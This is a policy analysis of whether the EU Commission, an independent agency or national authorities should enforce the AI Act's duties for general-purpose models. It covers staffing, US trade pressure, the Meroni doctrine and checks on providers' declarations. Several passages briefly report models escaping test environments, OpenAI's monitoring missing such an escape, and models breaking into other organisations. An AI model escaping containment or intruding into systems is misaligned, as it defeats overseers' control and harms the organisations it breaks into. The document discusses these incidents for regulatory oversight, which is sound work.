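Parliament and the Council decided in 2023 that the Commission should supervise general-purpose models. Critics have since questioned this choice, mainly because most leading developers are American and the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States. Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) argues that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog. Some governments would prefer national authorities to keep more power, and some business leaders want lighter regulation.

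### The case for the Commission

The Commission says it can use what it learns under one law to enforce another. For example, it has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), so it now supervises OpenAI under both the DSA and the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks the DSA should deal with risks from the chatbot's design and use, such as those to elections and minors. The EU still needs the AI Act to cover how OpenAI builds and trains its models. Böswald wants the two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments, which should be easier inside one institution than between two.

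Zenner and Koomen write in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026) that the AI Office has struggled to coordinate with the teams responsible for the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on dominant platforms, even on shared problems such as deepfakes.

Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) makes a better argument. It recommends an independent agency for the DSA but says that one "may be currently unsuitable" for the AI Act. Bruegel doubts that an agency would yet both improve enforcement of the AI Act and be legally and technically feasible. Bruegel's *How can political European Commission be effective digital watchdog* adds that the DSA's legal framework is stable enough for an outside body to take over enforcement.

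The AI Act is much less settled. Legislators rewrote parts of it in July 2026, the AI Office has to review the code of practice by July 2027, and no court has decided whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. While the rules keep changing, it helps to have the people who enforce them work alongside the people who draft the amendments. But this is only an argument for waiting, and it will be much weaker once the EU courts have decided a few cases.

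### The case for an independent EU agency

Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen have made one of the most detailed recent proposals. Koomen is an independent analyst, and Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the AI Act. Voss has also complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, so his criticism and theirs are not entirely independent.

Zenner and Koomen count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies with a role in applying them. They mainly object that the Commission proposes laws, enforces them and evaluates the results, while also bargaining with governments inside and outside the EU. They think this has taught companies to treat compliance as negotiable. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. Koomen adds in Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap experts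 say* (2026) that many existing bodies lack the staff, expertise or independence to act consistently.

Their plan starts with a forum, modelled on a British one, in which existing regulators would coordinate. During the 2028–2034 budget period, the EU would turn its Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages funding programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. The new agency would have independent powers to investigate and audit the largest platforms and the providers of general-purpose models. CERRE, another think tank, has proposed a European Digital Agency that could take over all the Commission's enforcement under the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act's rules for models. Zenner and Koomen point out that CERRE's members include several companies that such an agency would supervise.

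An independent agency is attractive because its officials would only have to supervise. The AI Office has to promote the use of AI in Europe as well as supervise the companies that supply it, and the commissioners who decide on fines also have to consider other matters, such as steel tariffs and the next budget.

Research on other regulators gives the idea moderate support. Bruegel cites Koop and Hanretty's study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, which found that formally independent authorities had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Reputation is an imperfect measure of quality, however. Studies of energy, telecoms and financial regulators found that independence had either a positive effect or none. Bruegel also cites Ma, who found that independence improved competition enforcement, but not when governments kept some control over the agency.

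A new agency would help only if governments did not interfere with it, and they often try to influence appointments. Zenner and Koomen cite the Commission's alleged attempt to install one of its own officials as European Data Protection Supervisor, and Ireland's appointment of a former Meta lobbyist to its data protection authority.

### The case for a larger national share

Hardly anyone wants 27 authorities to examine the same frontier model. The governments that resist centralisation mostly want to protect existing responsibilities. According to Zenner and Koomen, Ireland wants to keep its role as host to most of the American platforms, and Germany wants to preserve the powers of its federal and state authorities. Governments also won several national exceptions in the July 2026 amendment.

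National authorities have one legal advantage over the Commission. The DSA requires the "complete independence" of the national authorities that enforce it, but sets no similar requirement for the Commission (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The AI Act has the same gap, since Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently but no equivalent rule covers the AI Office. Giving exclusive power to the one supervisor without a duty of independence is an odd way to prevent political interference.

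A second supervisor is also useful when the main one is slow. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT within months of its release, when the Commission had no power over models. Under the current rules, if the Commission decides not to pursue a model provider, no other authority can enforce the model duties.

Giving every authority the power to act would bring back the duplication that centralisation was meant to end. A more modest change would let a national authority take a case to the AI Board for a public opinion if it had asked the Commission to act and received no reply within a fixed period. National experts could also work on the AI Office's evaluations, just as the European Central Bank supervises large banks with teams that combine its own staff and national supervisors.

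### The case for less EU supervision

The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter of 15 October, presents the business view. Its 59 signatories, from companies and universities across the EU, warn EU leaders that Europe is competing with a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power. The first of their five priorities is "Simplification over Suffocation".

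For frontier models, the strongest version of this view is that EU supervision adds little safety for its cost. The leading developers are in the United States and China, several of them wrote safety frameworks before any law required it, and they know far more about their models than 40 officials in Brussels. A company that finds EU supervision too burdensome can release its best model there later, or not at all, leaving European businesses with weaker tools.

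But the competitiveness argument applies better to the rules for high-risk systems, which affect thousands of European companies, than to the safety duties for the most capable models. Mistral was the only EU developer on Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above the systemic-risk threshold. For most European companies, the safety duties fall on their suppliers rather than on them. The argument would be stronger if developers began withholding models from Europe and cited these duties as the reason.

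Others want international bodies to do more. Finland and Norway have proposed one to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed up, according to Uuk. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The EU also belongs to an international network of government evaluators, alongside the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others. According to Lawfare, the network is developing shared approaches to testing. These projects could save the AI Office a lot of work, because a good test for biological risk developed in Britain would be just as useful to the EU.

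None of them can yet replace EU supervision, and the Commission backs the Finnish and Norwegian plan as an addition to it. The main obstacle is the United States government, which opposes international regulation because it believes such regulation would harm innovation. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reports that the American AI safety centre had no head in November and was being drawn closer to the White House. Uuk notes that the EU hopes for more from the new Congress, though von der Leyen expects this to take time. The case for replacing EU supervision would be considerably stronger if an international body had the right to inspect American developers. Without that right, the EU would be giving up existing powers in favour of a body that could only request cooperation.

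### Staff, pay and budget

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen put the safety unit, which is probably the same group, at "over 40", and The New York Times gave a figure of about 40 in September. All of these numbers are small for a team whose job includes reading Model Reports, testing models and investigating incidents.

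The Office as a whole has grown more slowly than the Commission announced. In May 2024 the Commission expected it to have more than 140 staff when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). By that December it had about 85, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act (Voss, *Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). The Office passed 125 in 2025 and had just over 140 by mid-2026, roughly two years late. Another 38 people are now joining (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). The Commission planned to recruit the same number when it asked for more responsibility over AI systems, so many of the new staff will probably supervise products.

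Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. Its initial budget was £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The budgets may cover different periods and activities, so the comparison is rough. The gap is still striking, because Britain has no equivalent law to enforce and its institute can spend nearly all its time on research and testing.

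Transformer gives several reasons for the gap. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities, while the British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Recent vacancies at the Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes, but top AI companies pay some technical staff seven figures. The British institute can pay more than normal civil service rates. EU recruitment also takes months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

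An independent EU agency would not automatically solve this. EU agencies generally hire under the same staff rules as the Commission, including the pay scales and the citizenship requirement, so turning the AI Office into an agency would leave most of the problem in place. The European Central Bank sets its own employment conditions, and legislators could try to give an AI agency similar freedom. National authorities would be in a worse position because 27 of them would be competing for the same few specialists. Koop and Hanretty's finding that larger competition authorities do better work also supports having one central supervisor.

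Voss wanted the Office to have more than 200 people in its compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. The non-profit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and eight think tanks and dozens of experts repeated that number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Czech site expects that, until the team grows, companies are more likely to hear from the Office because of a complaint than a routine check.

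Money for more staff has to come from the EU budget. The DSA lets the Commission charge very large platforms an annual fee for supervision, but the AI Act has no such fee for model providers. Adding one would be sensible whichever body supervises them, since 3,000 pages of safety documentation cost OpenAI very little compared with a training run. The 2028 to 2034 budget, which governments are negotiating now, will probably affect the Office's size more than the promise of "adequate resources" in Article 64(3). If the safety unit still had about 40 people in 2028, with perhaps a hundred or more models above the threshold, the Commission would struggle to argue that it is the best place for scarce expertise.

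### Trade pressure from the United States

Donald Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose sanctions on EU officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, according to Bruegel. The United States has also openly asked for concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, called this blackmail.

The Commission's record under this pressure is mixed. Zenner and Koomen report that it delayed DMA decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats. In early 2026, von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine on Google that competition officials had already prepared. Yet the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in 2025, according to CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). In late July 2026, ABC News reported billions of euros in fines on large technology companies over the previous week.

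Under the DSA, the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million in December 2025 and the Chinese-owned shop Temu €200 million in May 2026. The Temu fine is reported in a headline beside Cuomo's article, *The EU adopts an Action Plan on AI risks and cyber threats* (2026). CFG counted 19 DSA enforcement actions between May and autumn 2025, mostly to protect minors. The US government probably objects less to those cases than to cases about political speech. In September 2026, MEPs were still demanding that the Commission force Meta to change the "addictive" design of its platforms (Digital Journal, *EU lawmakers demand Brussels force Meta to 'protect' European children*, 2026).

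The Commission seems to be delaying enforcement rather than abandoning it. In March 2026, Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had enforced the digital rules wrongly, but noted that outsiders can rarely prove that an authority should have opened a case and did not. Delay would do more damage under the AI Act than under competition law, because companies replace AI models much faster than search engines.

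Bruegel uses a simple game to explain how an independent agency might resist threats. The numbers in the table are invented but fit the game's assumptions. Enforcement raises the EU's payoff by 3 and lowers the United States' by 2. A trade war then lowers the EU's payoff by 5 and the United States' by another 1.

| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces its rules | EU −2, US −3 | EU +3, US −2 |
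| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −1 | EU 0, US 0 |

Tariffs make the United States worse off whatever the EU does, so normally it would not impose them, and the EU would enforce its rules and gain 3. But if the United States credibly threatens to retaliate every time the EU enforces its rules, the EU gets −2 from enforcing them and 0 from giving in, and a political Commission gives in.

An agency that cares only about enforcing the law would do so despite the threat. If the United States knew this, it would have little reason to threaten tariffs. But a president who had promised them in public might impose them anyway, leaving the EU with a payoff of −2, worse than if it had given in. The game therefore supports an agency only if the United States believes that EU leaders cannot influence the agency's decisions. They might still be able to, by cutting its budget or amending the law.

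The United States can also use access to AI models as leverage. In June 2026 it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users outside the country, as described in the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026). The EU had some access by September, when ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but an independent agency would be just as exposed to such restrictions as the Commission.

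The opposite danger is that the Commission could be too hard on American companies to help European ones. Bruegel thinks the vagueness of "systemic risk" leaves room for this. So far the Commission has publicly confirmed asking only OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both had disclosed models breaking into other organisations, so there is no sign of unfairness in that choice. It would look unfair if Mistral had a comparable incident and the Commission didn't ask about it.

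The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, is part of the Commission, but its head may not take instructions from anyone about investigations. Legislators could give the head of the AI Office the same protection and leave the final decision on fines to the commissioners. The Commission president could still delay a fine, but investigators could finish and publish their findings first, which would make the delay visible.

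### Data protection and the trouble with national supervision

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads most cross-border cases. Many large American technology companies chose Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission became their lead regulator for the whole EU. If the AI Act had copied the GDPR, Ireland could also have supervised the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have offices in Dublin.

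The Irish authority dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision, according to the privacy group noyb, cited in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026). Enforcement elsewhere is uneven. In 2024, German authorities issued 416 fines, Spain's 281 and Italy's 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each.

These figures are weaker evidence for central supervision than they seem. Noyb often litigates against the Irish authority, and complaints that end in a settlement may be counted as undecided. The number of fines also depends on a country's size and habits, and Germany has more than a dozen data protection authorities. Ireland imposed the largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, but only after the other national authorities, through the European Data Protection Board, overruled its plan not to fine the company.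 This is probably the most useful part of the GDPR's record, because it shows that national supervision of a large company can work when other authorities can correct the one in charge.

Member states have also been slow to set up their authorities under the AI Act. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their single contact points, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. Member states' comments of February 2026, compiled by the Council of the EU, include a request for more time to settle national supervisory structures or, failing that, a pause before the Commission could start legal proceedings over the delay.

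Many governments evidently could not have supervised frontier models from August 2026. The delay is weaker evidence that they could not do so in the long run, because a government has little reason to hurry when legislators keep postponing the high-risk rules. If most national authorities were well staffed by the end of 2027, they could realistically take on a larger role, at least in joint evaluations.

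### The Meroni doctrine and how other EU supervisors got their powers

Even if EU leaders agreed on an independent agency, EU law would limit the powers they could give it. That limit comes from a 1958 judgment in a case brought by Meroni, an Italian steel company. Europe's coal and steel authority had let outside bodies run a scheme that charged companies for imported scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. The treaties give responsibility for policy to particular institutions, and delegating it would upset the balance between them.

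The Court relaxed the rule in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the power of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to ban short selling, which means betting that a share price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the law set out precisely when ESMA could use it. Agencies can therefore have some discretion if legislators define its limits.

ESMA began directly supervising credit rating agencies in 2011, after the financial crisis showed how badly some of them had judged risky mortgage investments. The EU gave it this power through ordinary legislation on the single market, the same kind of legal basis as the AI Act's main rules. The law lists the possible infringements in detail and sets a range of fines for them, in order to leave ESMA little room for policy choices. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority will directly supervise 40 large financial groups on a similar model,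 according to Bruegel.

The European Central Bank got its supervisory powers by a different route. Article 127(6) of the EU treaty allows governments to give it specific tasks in banking supervision if they agree unanimously. They did so in 2013, during the euro crisis, and the Bank has supervised the largest banks directly since November 2014. The Meroni limits on agencies do not constrain it in the same way, because it is an EU institution whose independence the treaty guarantees. The treaties contain no similar article for AI, so ESMA is the more realistic model.

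No court has ruled on how the doctrine would apply to the AI Act, but a rough assessment is possible:

| Power | Room for judgement | Could an agency have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a training summary follows the template | Very little | Yes |
| Requesting documents and evaluating models | Mostly technical | Very likely |
| Fining a provider for misleading answers | Limited by a maximum fine | Probably |
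| Designating a model under Annex XIII | Considerable, but the Act lists criteria | Probably |
| Taking a model off the market because of systemic risk | Very wide | Doubtful without more precise criteria |
| Changing the 10^25 FLOP threshold | Amounts to changing the law | No |

The power to withdraw a model is the most important one and the hardest to delegate, because the Act sets no maximum acceptable risk. Whoever makes the decision has to weigh a possible catastrophe against the loss to everyone who uses the model. Legislators could solve this by writing measurable limits into the law, which would also answer the complaint that companies set their own. Alternatively, the agency could investigate and recommend a withdrawal and the Commission could decide, but the Commission would then keep the power most exposed to American pressure.

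Zenner and Koomen hope to avoid a long legal fight by transforming an existing agency. But executive agencies currently work under the Commission's supervision, and their governing rules exclude tasks that require political discretion. Parliament and the Council would have to give the new agency its own powers and amend Article 88 of the AI Act, which gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise models. Reusing the agency might save time on offices and recruitment but would not save much time on legislation.

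### Checking what companies declare

The November 2026 open letter by The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asks for better checks on companies, not for a new supervisor. According to Uuk, its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, while the latest models have acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities. They also say full enforcement would benefit European companies.

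They are right about the declarations, which cover everything from training compute to incidents. The Commission can test models itself, but with about 40 people it can test only a few a year.

Some checks would take fairly little work. Suppose a company declares that it used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new model, just under the systemic-risk threshold, but its cloud invoices show that it rented 10,000 H100 chips for 40 days. At half their peak speed, those chips could have done 1.7 × 10^25 operations, almost twice the declared amount. The company may have a good explanation, such as failed experiments, which do not count, but the AI Office would know what to ask. The Office could also repeat a few randomly chosen tests from each Model Report and compare the results.

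Industry objects that deep checks create their own costs and risks. CCIA Europe, for example, wanted anything deeper than API access to be a last resort. Every additional outsider with access to a model's weights could leak or lose them. Providers can also argue that fines for misleading answers to formal requests should already discourage lying.

The fine helps less with honest mistakes. OpenAI's own monitoring missed the escape of its models, so if the company had sincerely said at the time that its test environments were secure, it would still have been wrong. This is a good reason for some outside checking. Comparing invoices or repeating tests through an API would not require the provider to hand over the weights.

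Nobody outside the companies has systematically checked the declarations, so their accuracy is not yet known. If the AI Office checked a random sample of twenty and found only small errors, industry would have a good argument for leaving most of the testing to providers. If it found several models declared on the wrong side of the threshold, or dangerous abilities that the companies' testers had missed, the EU would need many more evaluators, whether they worked for the Commission or for an agency.
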